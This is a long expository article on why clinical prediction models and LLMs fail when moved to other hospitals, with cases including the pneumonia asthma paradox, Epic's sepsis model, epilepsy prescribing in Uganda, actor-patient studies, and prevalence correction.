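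The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each item in the record a weight. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on patients. They could have removed the asthma error, but they had no way to see what similar errors the networks had learned. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma was protective, but the researchers could correct this by changing the weight for asthma.

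Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate kind of readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model adds up separate risk scores for each item in a patient's record and for a few pairs of items, so a doctor can inspect each score as a graph. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The model also predicted lower risk for patients who had not had a common blood test of kidney function, which suggests that doctors skip the test when a patient looks well.

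An expert can delete or redraw a graph that looks wrong. This works well for asthma, because any doctor would find the rule absurd, but subtler patterns are harder to catch. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana believes that the networks of the 1990s had also learned the chest pain pattern, which nobody noticed at the time.

Whether the model needs repair also depends on what it is used for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unedited version correct for an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, but a doctor deciding how to treat a patient needs a different model.

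### When the doctor ordered the test

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 272 common laboratory tests in all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. The hour a doctor ordered a test helped predict whether the patient would die, and for some tests it was a better predictor than the result. According to a review, *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, hospitals collect routine samples early in the morning so that the results are ready for the ward round. A sample taken at another hour therefore often means that somebody was worried about the patient.

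A model can use this worry without information about its cause, which improves its forecasts at the hospital where it was trained. But if another hospital draws routine blood at midnight, or has no laboratory staff at night, the same hour of a blood test indicates something different about the patient, or nothing.

Researchers can also mistake such habits for biology. The review describes a daily rhythm in the blood glucose of critically ill patients, which researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work showed that at least part of the rhythm arose because staff tested sicker patients more often.

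Some developers now try to limit the effect. *Development and validation of SXI++ large numerical model (LNM) algorithm* describes COMPOSER, a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. COMPOSER gives recent measurements more weight than old ones, which is meant to keep it from relying on how often staff test sick patients. It also makes no prediction when a patient's data look too unlike its training data. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* takes the more modest step of measuring how much the pattern of testing contributes to its model's predictions. Removing that pattern could help a model work at other hospitals but make it less accurate at its original one, because doctors who order tests out of worry are often right to worry.

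### A sepsis score at another hospital

Epic, whose customers' records were used to train Comet, also sells a sepsis model. The company built it with a form of logistic regression on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre, 7% of which involved sepsis.

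Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model, compared with Epic's own figures of 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, compared with 7% of all patients. In 1,000 hospital stays, it would raise almost 200 alerts and catch a little over 20 of the 70 cases.

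Much of the disagreement was about what counts as a successful prediction. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which record what a hospital charged for. The Michigan researchers thought this definition was too imprecise, although they did not call Epic's analysis wrong. They also excluded scores the model gave after clinicians had acted. A model can look accurate if its score rises once a doctor has started treatment, but by then the doctor no longer needs the alert. The drop from Epic's figures to 0.63 therefore reflects a stricter test as well as a different hospital.

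University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study in which the model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. In 2022 Epic introduced a second version, which hospitals could train on their own patients' data. TechTarget reported that a pooled analysis of studies of Epic's models still found accuracy below the company's figures and recommended local validation.

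Nigam Shah of Stanford says predictions such as sepsis and readmission should not be expected to transfer between hospitals. In the Stanford HAI article, he proposes that hospitals share recipes for training and testing local models rather than finished models. He notes that vendors have reason to prefer finished models, because they earn more by training a model once and selling it many times.

### Children with epilepsy at two Ugandan clinics

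LLMs can acquire habits from text as well as from records. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model would prescribe for Ugandan children as their own doctors did. They used records from two referral centres with specialist paediatric neurologists, covering 332 patients at Clinic A and 367 at Clinic B, most of whom had several visits.

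For each of a child's first three visits, the model received the notes up to the moment of prescribing and any earlier prescriptions. It then proposed three regimens, each containing one or more of ten antiseizure drugs. The researchers counted a success if any of the three contained exactly the drugs the physician prescribed. They ignored doses, so a proposal with the right drug at a dangerous dose would still count.

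The main model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the same one that reviewed prescriptions in north-west England. With a prompt that described the task but gave little clinical guidance, it matched the physician in about half of the visits. Clinicians then helped write a more detailed prompt, and two paediatric neurologists reviewed the resulting answers for 20 children at Clinic A. The researchers had chosen these children so that mistakes would be common.

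The neurologists repeatedly commented that the model recommended drugs that were hard to get locally and underused those on the national formulary. One reviewer pointed out that valproate, an older drug, was on the formulary and easier to get than levetiracetam, which the model preferred. The neurologists also noted that the model tended to treat any new seizure as a sign that the drugs had failed. In a child with epilepsy, an infection can bring on a seizure even when the drugs are working, and the right response may be to treat the infection and keep the epilepsy drugs the same.

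Other mistakes had little to do with Uganda and would also need correcting at a hospital in Boston. The model treated old drugs as current, confused types of seizure, did not account for a child's growth when judging the dose, and missed harmful drug combinations.

### Learning from 50 patients

Rajesh and colleagues developed MANANA, a method that improves the prompt without changing the model. The method drew on data from 150 visits by 50 patients at Clinic A, and the researchers compared versions of the prompt using data from 20 more patients.

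The same LLM performs three roles, with different instructions for each. The Predictor proposes three regimens for a visit. The Inspector compares them with the physician's prescription and drafts a possible lesson. After every ten visits, the Architect adds recurring lessons to the prompt. Each lesson needs support from at least two visits, so that a general rule isn't based on one unusual child.

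One version of MANANA keeps a list of rules. It learned, for example, to continue a regimen that a child tolerates unless the notes suggest a change, and not to increase treatment after a single seizure with fever. Another version writes instructions for a few specialist prompts, each of which looks for one kind of clinical information and passes it to the Predictor. The table gives results for the specialist version and for Consilium, a system of specialist prompts that the researchers designed by hand from the neurologists' comments.

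| Share of visits that matched the physician | Clinic A, first visit | Clinic A, third visit | Clinic B, first visit | Clinic B, third visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 37.1% | 53.1% | 44.5% | 51.9% |
| Doctor-written prompt | 66.0% | 75.6% | 65.9% | 71.8% |
| MANANA | 77.1% | 89.6% | 73.4% | 84.3% |
| Consilium | 79.5% | 91.0% | 71.5% | 86.8% |

Over all three visits, MANANA beat the bare prompt by 38.8 percentage points at Clinic A (95% confidence interval 33.6 to 44.0) and 33.7 at Clinic B (29.0 to 38.4). The doctor-written prompt achieved about two thirds of that gain at both clinics without training on local cases. Clinicians who can write down what they know may therefore get most of the benefit with a much simpler system.

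Distilling the cases into rules seemed to help. Agreement at Clinic A's third visit was 84.5% with the list of rules, but only 57.9% when the researchers pasted raw training cases into the prompt instead. A 20-billion-parameter model usually did better with rules learned by the 120-billion-parameter model than with rules it had learned itself, which could be useful to a clinic that can afford only a small computer.

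Simple statistical models learned Clinic A's prescribing habits, but those habits were a poor guide to prescriptions at Clinic B. One model was essentially a table of how often doctors prescribed each drug for each type and frequency of seizure. For children on a single drug, it matched the physician in 67–75% of visits at Clinic A, well above the bare LLM, but in only 38–41% at Clinic B, below the bare LLM. The match rate for XGBoost, a more flexible method based on decision trees, fell from 64–71% at Clinic A to 42–46% at Clinic B.

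The two clinics prescribed differently, and Clinic B combined drugs more often. Its notes also omitted seizure frequency in 81% of visits, compared with 47% at Clinic A, so the simple models had less information to use. MANANA was also trained only on Clinic A's data, but rules such as continuing a tolerated regimen apply almost anywhere.

### How much of the improvement was local?

Rajesh and colleagues attribute the model's mistakes with the bare prompt to Western prescribing habits. The neurologists' comments partly support this, but other results in the paper suggest much of the improvement was more general.

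The researchers gave the same bare prompt to MedGemma-27B, an LLM that Google had adapted for medicine. For children on a single drug at Clinic A, it matched the physician in 68% to 85% of visits, compared with 44% to 59% for gpt-oss-120b. MedGemma-27B had not been trained on any of the clinics' cases, so a lack of local knowledge cannot fully explain gpt-oss-120b's low score. In a separate test on American hospital records, where Western habits should help, MANANA still raised agreement from 36.0% to 47.3%.

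The test with Consilium suggests the same. Removing its formulary specialist lowered agreement in five of the six combinations of clinic and visit. But removing either the diagnosis specialist or the treatment history specialist lowered it in all six, so knowledge of the local drug list was not obviously the most valuable part.

A different prescription is also not necessarily a mistake. In the review of 20 children, each neurologist judged 60 visits, and together they accepted the model's answer in 104 of 120 judgments. The model had the doctor-written prompt but not MANANA's training, and 13 of the children were chosen because it had failed to match their physicians. The neurologists could see the model's reasoning, which may have made them more lenient, and sometimes they accepted only one of its three options. Even so, many of the model's apparent errors were reasonable alternatives.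 Part of MANANA's gain may therefore come from replacing one acceptable drug with another that the local doctor preferred.

High agreement at later visits is less impressive than it looks, because doctors usually kept patients on the same drugs. They left the regimen unchanged in 85.1% of second and third visits at Clinic A and 76.6% at Clinic B, so a program that copied the last prescription would have matched them that often with a single guess. In the same analysis, MANANA scored 81.7% and 83.5% with three guesses.

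When the physician did change the regimen, MANANA matched the new one in 39.0% of visits at Clinic A and 55.6% at Clinic B, compared with 33.9% and 46.4% for the doctor-written prompt. Local learning therefore added only about five and nine percentage points at the visits where a doctor is most likely to want advice. The 81.7% is also lower than the 87% to 90% reported elsewhere in the paper for Clinic A's later visits, so small differences between the methods deserve little weight.

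First visits are a better test because the model has no earlier prescription to copy. On those visits, MANANA improved on the doctor-written prompt by 11 percentage points at Clinic A and 7.5 at Clinic B. But some children were probably already taking drugs when they arrived, and the notes could mention those drugs.

### Knowing when to pass a case on

Rajesh and colleagues also used MANANA to decide which cases a specialist should review. The method produces a series of prompts as it learns. They keep the five that did best on the 20 comparison patients and run all five on each new visit. If the prompts produce different regimens, confidence is low and the system can refer the case to a specialist.

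The confidence in a regimen is

C = the sum, over the five prompts, of w × π.

The weight of a prompt, w, is higher if the prompt did better on the comparison patients. The value of π depends on where that prompt lists the regimen: 0.85 for first place, 0.11 for second, 0.04 for third and zero if the regimen is absent. If the five prompts have equal weights, and four list valproate monotherapy first while one lists it second, the confidence is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.11, or about 0.70.

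The next table shows how often the system's top choice matched the physician's. This test is harder than the previous one because only one guess counts.

| Visits that the system keeps | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident quarter | 96% | 99% |
| Most confident half | 90% | 95% |
| All | 70% | 75% |

Agreement in the less confident half works out to only about 50% at Clinic A and 55% at Clinic B, so the system identifies the visits where it is likely to disagree with the physician. A busy clinic could send those visits to its specialist first.

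But the confident cases may also be the easy ones. Confidence was at least 0.90 in 33% of visits at Clinic A and 40% at Clinic B, yet it cannot exceed 0.85 if each prompt lists a regimen only once. It can go higher only when a prompt proposes the same drugs more than once, for example at different doses, because the researchers add those proposals together. That seems most likely when the notes give little reason to change the drugs. A system that is 99% accurate on children whose treatment should stay the same would save less specialist time than that figure suggests.

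The researchers also chose the cut-offs after the fact, whereas a clinic would have to set them in advance and check them as its patients change. They mention handling confident cases automatically in their abstract, but in their statement on responsible use they say a clinician should oversee every recommendation.

More fundamentally, the score estimates agreement with the physician. If all the doctors at a clinic make the same mistake, the learned prompts can all reproduce it, and the system will then assign it high confidence.

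### Copying good habits and bad ones

A model that adapts to local practice can learn to favor a drug because it suits the patients, or because it was the only one available. Rajesh and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The physicians' prescriptions reflect their judgment, but also the formulary, drug prices and how often children can return to the clinic.

Suppose doctors prefer levetiracetam for a certain group of children but have it in stock on only 30% of days. They prescribe valproate on the other 70%. A model trained on their prescriptions, without stock data, learns to recommend valproate and matches the doctors 70% of the time. If the supply then improves and levetiracetam is in stock on 90% of days, the doctors switch, but the model keeps recommending valproate and matches them only 10% of the time. The developer could not have foreseen this from the old prescriptions, because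 doctors who simply preferred valproate for 70% of the children would have left the same records.

Gorenshtein and colleagues suggested asking whether an association would persist without discriminatory care. We can similarly ask whether doctors would still prescribe a drug if every drug were in stock and free. If they would, the model has probably learned a medical judgment; otherwise, it has learned a response to a shortage. Recommending the available drug may still be right for today's patient, since a child who starts on levetiracetam and runs out next month could have a dangerous seizure, but the model's recommendation should change when the supply changes.

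One of the neurologists proposed having the clinician enter which drugs are available and affordable before the visit. The model could then learn what doctors prescribe when they have a choice. The clinician would have to ask the family what it can afford. Without this information, a model may have to guess. TextGrad, a competing method in the study, wrote detailed assumptions about drug stocks and costs into its prompt, although its training examples showed only which drugs the physicians had prescribed.

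Some bad habits aren't caused by shortages. In one reviewed case, a neurologist questioned why the physician had left the doses unchanged when the child was still having seizures, but acknowledged that the physician might have thought an increase would be futile. A rule to continue tolerated regimens would repeat that decision whether it was wise or careless, and a score that ignores doses would count it as a success.

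A habit can also be reasonable for most patients and harmful to a few. Valproate taken during pregnancy can cause birth defects and impair the child's development, so guidelines advise doctors to avoid it where possible in girls who could become pregnant. If a clinic prescribes it widely because it is cheap and effective, a model could learn to suggest it for a girl of 15 as readily as for a boy of five. A clinician might catch this, just as a doctor could catch the asthma rule, but only if the learned rule is written down plainly and the clinician notices that it makes no exception for girls who could become pregnant.

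Checking recommendations against patients' health would be better than checking them against prescriptions. Rajesh and colleagues partly did this by looking at later visits at Clinic A where the child's seizures had decreased or stopped, and MANANA matched the physician in 86.0% of them. But 92% of the visits with a recorded seizure status fell into that group, so it excluded few cases. The improvement also came before the prescription the model had to predict, so it is weak evidence of whether that prescription worked.

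The researchers are now trying to predict seizure control directly, so a model's recommendations could differ from local doctors' choices for a good reason. But this could create the reverse of the asthma problem. Doctors tend to add a second drug when a child's seizures resist the first, so children on two drugs may still have more seizures than children on one. A model trained on those outcomes could rate the second drug as harmful.

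## Do doctors notice the context that models miss?

A common argument for leaving decisions to doctors is that they can learn facts about a patient that no model has. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave its best-known example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Somebody who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because broken legs are too rare for anyone to have included them as an input.

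Meehl was mostly defending formulas, though. He reviewed about 20 comparisons between clinicians' predictions and statistical ones, and in all but one the formula did at least as well. He also warned that people too often think they have found a broken-leg case. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula make more bad exceptions than good ones. A doctor's hunch that a patient is unreliable is rarely as plain or as decisive as a broken leg.

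Another psychologist, Gordon Allport, had objected to applying group figures to individuals. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, this doesn't mean that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. The meningitis example supports him, since no patient at the second hospital had the 20% risk that was correct on average. But the objection is only useful to someone who can find out which group the patient belongs to. Meehl later replied that a man forced to play Russian roulette just once would still prefer the revolver with one bullet to the one with five. The case for relying on the doctor therefore depends on how often doctors find out which group their patient belongs to.

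### Actors in the waiting room

Between April 2007 and April 2009, Weiner and colleagues sent actors to 111 internists at 14 practices to test whether doctors notice a patient's context. Moyer (2010) reports in *Patients' life circumstances an important factor in care* that the actors made 399 unannounced visits and recorded them. The actors followed four scripts and gave one medical hint and one hint about the patient's life in every visit.

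In one script, a patient's asthma was getting worse. A medical hint might be wheezing at night, and a contextual one might be a lost job. What the doctor learned by asking depended on the version. In some versions the patient had acid reflux, which can aggravate asthma. In others he could not afford his inhaler, had both problems, or had neither. The researchers used a randomized design to vary which version each doctor saw, so they could compare the same case with and without each complication.

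| Version of the case | Visits with an error-free plan |
|---|---|
| No complication | 73% |
| Medical complication only | 38% |
| Contextual complication only | 22% |
| Both | 9% |

Doctors asked about 63% of the medical hints and 51% of the contextual ones. Asking was usually necessary for a good plan but often not enough, and doctors got only 22% of plans right when there was a contextual problem to find. Some of the mistakes had nothing to do with context, since doctors also made errors in 27% of the uncomplicated visits. Relative to the 73% of plans they got right in those visits, they handled the contextual problem about 30% of the time (22 ÷ 73) and the medical one about 52% of the time (38 ÷ 73). If the two problems caused errors independently, about 11% of plans (0.73 × 0.30 × 0.52) should have been right when both were present. The actual figure was 9%, so there is little sign that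 a medical problem distracted doctors from the contextual one.

Weiner told Moyer that a doctor can hear a hint and learn nothing from it. When a patient says that life has been tough since he lost his job, doctors often say they are sorry to hear it, when it would be more useful to ask how it has been tough.

A model that saw only the medical record would have got almost none of the contextually complicated cases right, because the deciding fact came out in conversation. Doctors got 22% of them right, so being in the room gave them a real advantage, but they failed to use it in most cases.

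The researchers built an opportunity for error into every visit and used only four cases, so the 22% does not measure how often doctors handle context correctly in ordinary practice. It is also less certain that doctors ask less about patients' lives than about their symptoms. *Contextual Errors Lead to Avoidable Cost* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2009), an earlier analysis of 98 doctors presented at a conference, found that they elicited contextual information about as often as medical information (69% and 70%). Even so, they made good plans less often when the complication was contextual (15%) than when it was medical (29%).

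### The cost of a missed hint

In *Uncharted territory*, Schwartz, Weiner and colleagues used the rates of Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, to price the services that doctors had wrongly ordered or left out in the 399 visits. The errors came to about $174,000, or $436 per visit. A reviewer with only the medical records would have found $8,745 of this, about 5%, and a developer who used those records to look for bad care would miss the rest.

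In the 2009 analysis, the predicted cost of contextual errors was $74,697 in the cases with only a contextual complication, compared with $14,967 for medical errors in the cases with only a medical one. These figures are for fictional patients. Doctors who missed the context were more likely to omit services the patient needed and to order unneeded ones. Schwartz and Weiner own a consulting company that offers the kind of undercover visit used in the study, although they had received no payments from it.

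Doctors may do better when they know they are being tested. In *Comparing Announced with Unannounced Standardized Patients for Assessing Diagnostic Error*, Schwartz, Weiner and Binns-Calvey (2011) compared the 111 internists with 59 final-year medical students who saw the same actors in the same cases, but in an examination centre. The internists' odds of asking about a contextual hint were 34% lower than the students', and their odds of writing an appropriate plan were 57% lower. The researchers assumed that experienced doctors are at least as competent as students, and concluded that the unannounced test must be much harder.

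That assumption could be wrong. Students have recently practised interviewing actors and have no other patients waiting. The study cannot separate the effect of the announcement from the effect of experience, because no internist saw an announced actor and no student saw an unannounced one. Either way, a good exam score is weak evidence that a doctor will ask the same questions on a busy afternoon. The same caution applies to LLMs, because written test cases tend to contain little besides the relevant facts.

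### Can doctors learn to ask?

Training can have a large effect, at least in the short term. In *An Educational Intervention for Contextualizing Patient Care* (2010), Schwartz, Weiner and colleagues gave some final-year medical students a short course on asking about patients' circumstances. When the students saw patients they knew were actors, 90% of the trained students asked about contextual issues, compared with 62% of the others. The trained students wrote appropriate plans for 69% of the patients with such issues, while the untrained students did so for 22%.

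The gains in working clinics were smaller. For *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program*, Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) asked real patients at six Veterans Affairs (VA) medical centres to record their appointments. Trained coders listened to 4,496 visits with 666 clinicians, noted each hint, and checked whether the clinician had asked about it and adapted the plan. Clinicians then discussed anonymous examples at their regular meetings. In one, a patient's blood sugar had risen because somebody kept stealing his medicines from the entryway of his building, and the clinician arranged for him to collect them at the hospital pharmacy.

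Clinicians addressed 67% of the contextual problems before the feedback and 72% afterwards. Both figures are much higher than the 22% with actors, partly because the coders could count only problems that came up during the visit. Clinicians asked patients about 3,768 of the 6,860 hints, and 57% of those questions uncovered a problem. If the other 3,092 hints pointed to problems just as often, there were about 1,780 more problems, and patients volunteered 821 of them. Counting the remaining 950 or so would lower the share that clinicians addressed over the whole study from 71% to about 54%. The true figure is probably in between, because clinicians may have asked where they most suspected a problem.

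When an outcome was recorded for a problem, the original warning sign had improved in 73% of cases where the clinician adapted the plan and in 46% where the clinician did not. This gap probably exaggerates the benefit of adapting the plan, because some problems are easier both to plan for and to solve. A clinician can take a minute to arrange for tablets to be sent to a different address, but can do far less for a patient who is caring for a dying husband.

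The programme reportedly cost $337,242 and avoided $25.2 million of hospital admissions. The savings estimate comes from a 7% lower rate of hospital admission among patients whose clinicians had received the more intensive feedback (95% confidence interval 2% to 12%). If savings scale with that reduction, the interval corresponds to roughly $7 million to $43 million, much wider than the published range of $23.9 million to $26.6 million. The analysis adjusted for patients' age, sex, race and health risk, but apparently not for the date. Most of the centres received intensive feedback last, so a general fall in admissions over those two years could account for part of the difference. Emergency department visits did not change.

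Software can also remind doctors of a patient's context. In *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care* (2022), Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues tested such reminders in 452 visits at two academic centres in Chicago. All patients filled in a questionnaire about difficulties with their care, usually with help from a research assistant. In 177 randomly chosen visits, the software showed the doctor the patient's answers along with warning signs from the record, such as missed appointments.

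| | Usual care | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Hints the doctor asked about | 50.2% | 59.4% |
| Contextual problems addressed in the plan | 50.1% | 57.7% |
| Warning signs that later improved | 48.5% | 42.6% |

Doctors adapted more plans to their patients' circumstances, but the patients' problems did not clearly improve more often, since the difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. The researchers' main analysis also adjusted for whether the doctor had changed the plan, which removes the main way a reminder could have helped. Even without that adjustment, the trial was too small to settle the matter. If an adapted plan raised the chance of improvement by the full 27 percentage points seen at the VA centres, a 7.6-point increase in adapted plans would raise the improvement rate by only about two points.

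The doctors were much less likely to ask about a hint that the patient had ticked on the questionnaire than about one the patient mentioned aloud (adjusted odds ratio 0.15). Many did not ask about the ticked hints even though these were on the screen.

Doctors may also need more time. *Factors impacting the delivery of contextualized care in serious illness*, a focus group study, suggests longer appointments for complex patients and questions about context on medical history forms, but it did not test either proposal. Familiarity with the community should matter too. A doctor who grew up in Kashmir would presumably ask a patient with a thigh ulcer about a kangri, but none of these experiments compared local doctors with newcomers.

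### Testing for knowledge the model lacks

Researchers used the actors to test whether doctors would find planted facts. Economists and computer scientists have instead asked whether doctors' judgments contain useful information that is missing from a model's input.

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied the information radiologists saw. In the experiment's main design, 159 radiologists each read 60 chest X-rays and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. They read 15 with the image alone, 15 with an AI prediction, 15 with the patient's clinical history and 15 with both. The AI used only the image. Because the researchers randomly assigned cases to these conditions, they could attribute a difference in accuracy to the history rather than to the radiologist's skill or the case's difficulty. *OmniMechanism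 Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reuses this design.

The history made radiologists more accurate on average, but the AI predictions did not, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading, and also treated the two as independent evidence. Suppose a disease has a 50% chance of being present before the image is read, and a radiologist and the AI each then put it at 80%, or odds of four to one. If their evidence were independent, the combined odds would be sixteen to one, or 94%, but if both estimates rest on the same shadow in the same image, the probability is still 80%.

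The experiment shows that clinical history helps radiologists, but that history was already in the patient's file, so a developer could give it to a multimodal model along with the image. We therefore can't infer from the radiologists' advantage over this AI how they would compare with a newer one. The researchers also took the correct answers from a panel of expert radiologists, so the results measure agreement with experts, not what later happened to the patients.

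*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test that uses past decisions, so it needs no experiment. It checks whether doctors' decisions help predict the outcome among patients with the same model inputs. In the notation used for meningitis, it tests whether I(Y; D | X) is greater than zero, where D is the doctor's decision.

The test pairs patients with the same or nearly the same recorded data and repeatedly swaps the doctors' decisions within pairs at random. If the decisions reflect no information beyond those data, the swapped decisions should fit the outcomes about as well as the real ones. For example, if doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home in each of 100 pairs, and exactly one of the two turned out to need hospital care, random swapping would admit the right patient in about 50 pairs. If the doctors had chosen correctly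 in 65, random swapping would do at least that well only about 0.2% of the time.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency department patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors can decide whom to admit using the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine items, including blood pressure, haemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted. The doctors' decisions contained information about outcomes that the score lacked, although the score was arguably more accurate overall. This can happen if doctors notice something important in some patients but misjudge many others.

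A doctor's extra information might have come from a laboratory result that is in the record but not in the score, rather than from a conversation. A model with the whole record could use that result too. There is also a risk of circular reasoning. A patient in hospital may be more likely to get a transfusion than one at home, so if a transfusion counts as proof that the patient needed admission, admitting the patient can make the decision look correct.

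These studies are three years old, and software that reads scans has since become part of routine work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a program that detects pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. Over more than 100,000 scans, radiologists agreed with 84% of the program's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year.

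The fall may mean that radiologists learned to trust a good program, or that they stopped looking for reasons to disagree. Patient mortality did not change, but deaths are too coarse a measure to tell these explanations apart. The differences between radiologists are more informative. Some rejected half of the positive findings, while others accepted nearly all. Unless they were seeing very different patients, much of the disagreement must have come from the radiologists' habits, because the number of patients with a "broken leg" should not vary that much between radiologists.

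### Can language models spot the hints?

An LLM can read every note and transcript, so it might catch hints that doctors overlook. Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models to Identify Social Determinants of Health in Electronic Health Records*, trained models to search notes for problems such as unemployment or lack of transport. The models found about 94% of the patients whose notes mentioned such a problem, while diagnosis codes identified 2%. The test covered only a few dozen such patients, but the gap is large enough to show that diagnosis codes leave out much of what doctors write down.

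More recent models still make mistakes at this task. *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* (2026) examined 78 apparent errors by a model that extracted social circumstances. The answer key or the scoring was at fault in 23 of them. In the other 55, the model often recorded only one event of each kind per patient, or failed to connect information spread over a long passage. Either mistake could matter if a patient has changed jobs twice and lost his insurance because of the second change.

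Transcripts of conversations can also leave out context that models need. *SocialLM* (2025) used LLMs to judge how patients and clinicians related to each other, and examined the 50 passages on which the models did worst. Many were emotional or disjointed, and the researchers concluded that the words alone were not enough to follow them. In one, a frustrated patient said that several specialists had blamed everything on "arthritis" and ignored new symptoms.

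Missing tone and gesture may matter less for the hints Weiner studies. In *On paper it was a surgical success*, Dutch specialists recalled 25 cases in which they had adapted care to a patient's life. In 72% of the cases the clue was something the patient said, and in 44% it was a medical fact, with some overlap. Only 12% involved a non-verbal cue, such as a visible emotion or physical difficulty. The specialists may remember words better than gestures, and they chose the cases themselves. But if the proportions are roughly right, a model with a transcript and the medical record would receive most of the clues these doctors used.

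Direct comparisons of how well LLMs and clinicians spot contextual hints are hard to find. Nolan and Burke (2026) come close in *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, in which ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and a physician scored the same 12 conversations between medical students and actors. But the 74 scoring items cover how well the student took a history and presented the case, not whether the student overlooked a hint about the patient's life.

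Recordings like those from the VA centres would allow a better test. Trained coders agree about 85% of the time on whether a plan fits the patient's circumstances, so researchers could measure both an LLM and a doctor against the coders' judgments. But even a model with a perfect score could not find explanations that the recordings don't contain. Clinicians left 3,092 hints unexplored, and patients volunteered only 821 explanations, which leaves roughly three quarters of those hints unexplained.

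## Can a model be given the context it lacks?

Some missing context is much easier to supply than the rest. If a model assumes the wrong disease prevalence for a town, its developer can correct it with one multiplication. Guidelines are harder to supply because they need regular updates, and unrecorded facts are harder to supply than guidelines.

### Correcting for prevalence

Suppose a developer has tested the rash classifier from the earlier example only in the town where 2% of people have the disease. There, 15.5% of the people it flagged had the disease. The developer wants to know what that percentage would be in a town where 20% of people have the disease, without testing anyone there.

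The calculation uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

local odds = original odds × (local prevalence odds ÷ original prevalence odds).

In the first town, 18 of the flagged people were sick and 98 were healthy, so the original odds that a flagged person was sick are 18 ÷ 98, or 0.184. The prevalence odds are 0.02 ÷ 0.98 = 0.0204 in the first town and 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25 in the second, which is 12.25 times as high. Multiplying 0.184 by 12.25 gives odds of 2.25 for the second town, or a probability of 2.25 ÷ 3.25 = 69%, which matches the direct count.

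Statisticians call this prior correction. It follows from Bayes' rule, which splits the odds that a patient has the disease into two factors: how common the disease is, and how much more often a given result occurs in sick people than in healthy people. Prior correction replaces the first factor and keeps the second, so it works only if the disease presents the same way in both towns.

The developer also has to find out the local prevalence. Surveys are expensive, and a tempting shortcut is to work it out from the share of people whom the classifier flags:

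prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the second town, the classifier flags 260 people in 1,000, and the formula gives the correct prevalence: (0.26 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20, or 20%. In the town where people disguise the rash with a cream, the classifier misses half of the cases and flags only 180 people in 1,000. The formula gives a prevalence of 10%, half the true figure. A prior correction based on that estimate would put the risk for a patient the classifier clears at 1.2%, when the true risk is 12%.

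A clinic that has followed up some of its own patients can improve the model's risk estimates by recalibrating it to those patients' outcomes, as the second hospital in the meningitis example could. But recalibration usually keeps patients in the same order of risk, so it cannot separate those who took antibiotics from those who did not.

### Testing a model on local patients

To find out whether a disease looks different locally, a clinic has to test the model on local patients whose true diagnosis it knows. The number of sick people it needs is approximately

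n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) ÷ d²,

where s is the expected sensitivity and d is the acceptable margin of error at 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 0.05², or about 138. If the clinic tests patients as they arrive, it has to divide this number by the prevalence.

| Margin of error | Sick people needed | Patients to test at 20% prevalence | Patients to test at 2% prevalence |
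|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 170 | 1,700 |
| 5 points | 138 | 690 | 6,900 |
| 3 points | 380 | 1,900 | 19,000 |

A clinic with 30 suitable patients a day would need about eight months to reach 6,900, and every patient would need a reliable reference test such as a skin scraping. Separate estimates for men and women would roughly double the number of patients needed. The clinic might also have to repeat the work when the developer releases a new version of the model.

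Testing only the people the model flags is much cheaper, but it does not show how many sick people the model misses. A clinic could instead collect confirmed cases from a specialist, though these patients may not be typical. For example, people with ringworm who reach a dermatologist are more likely to have already used a steroid cream.

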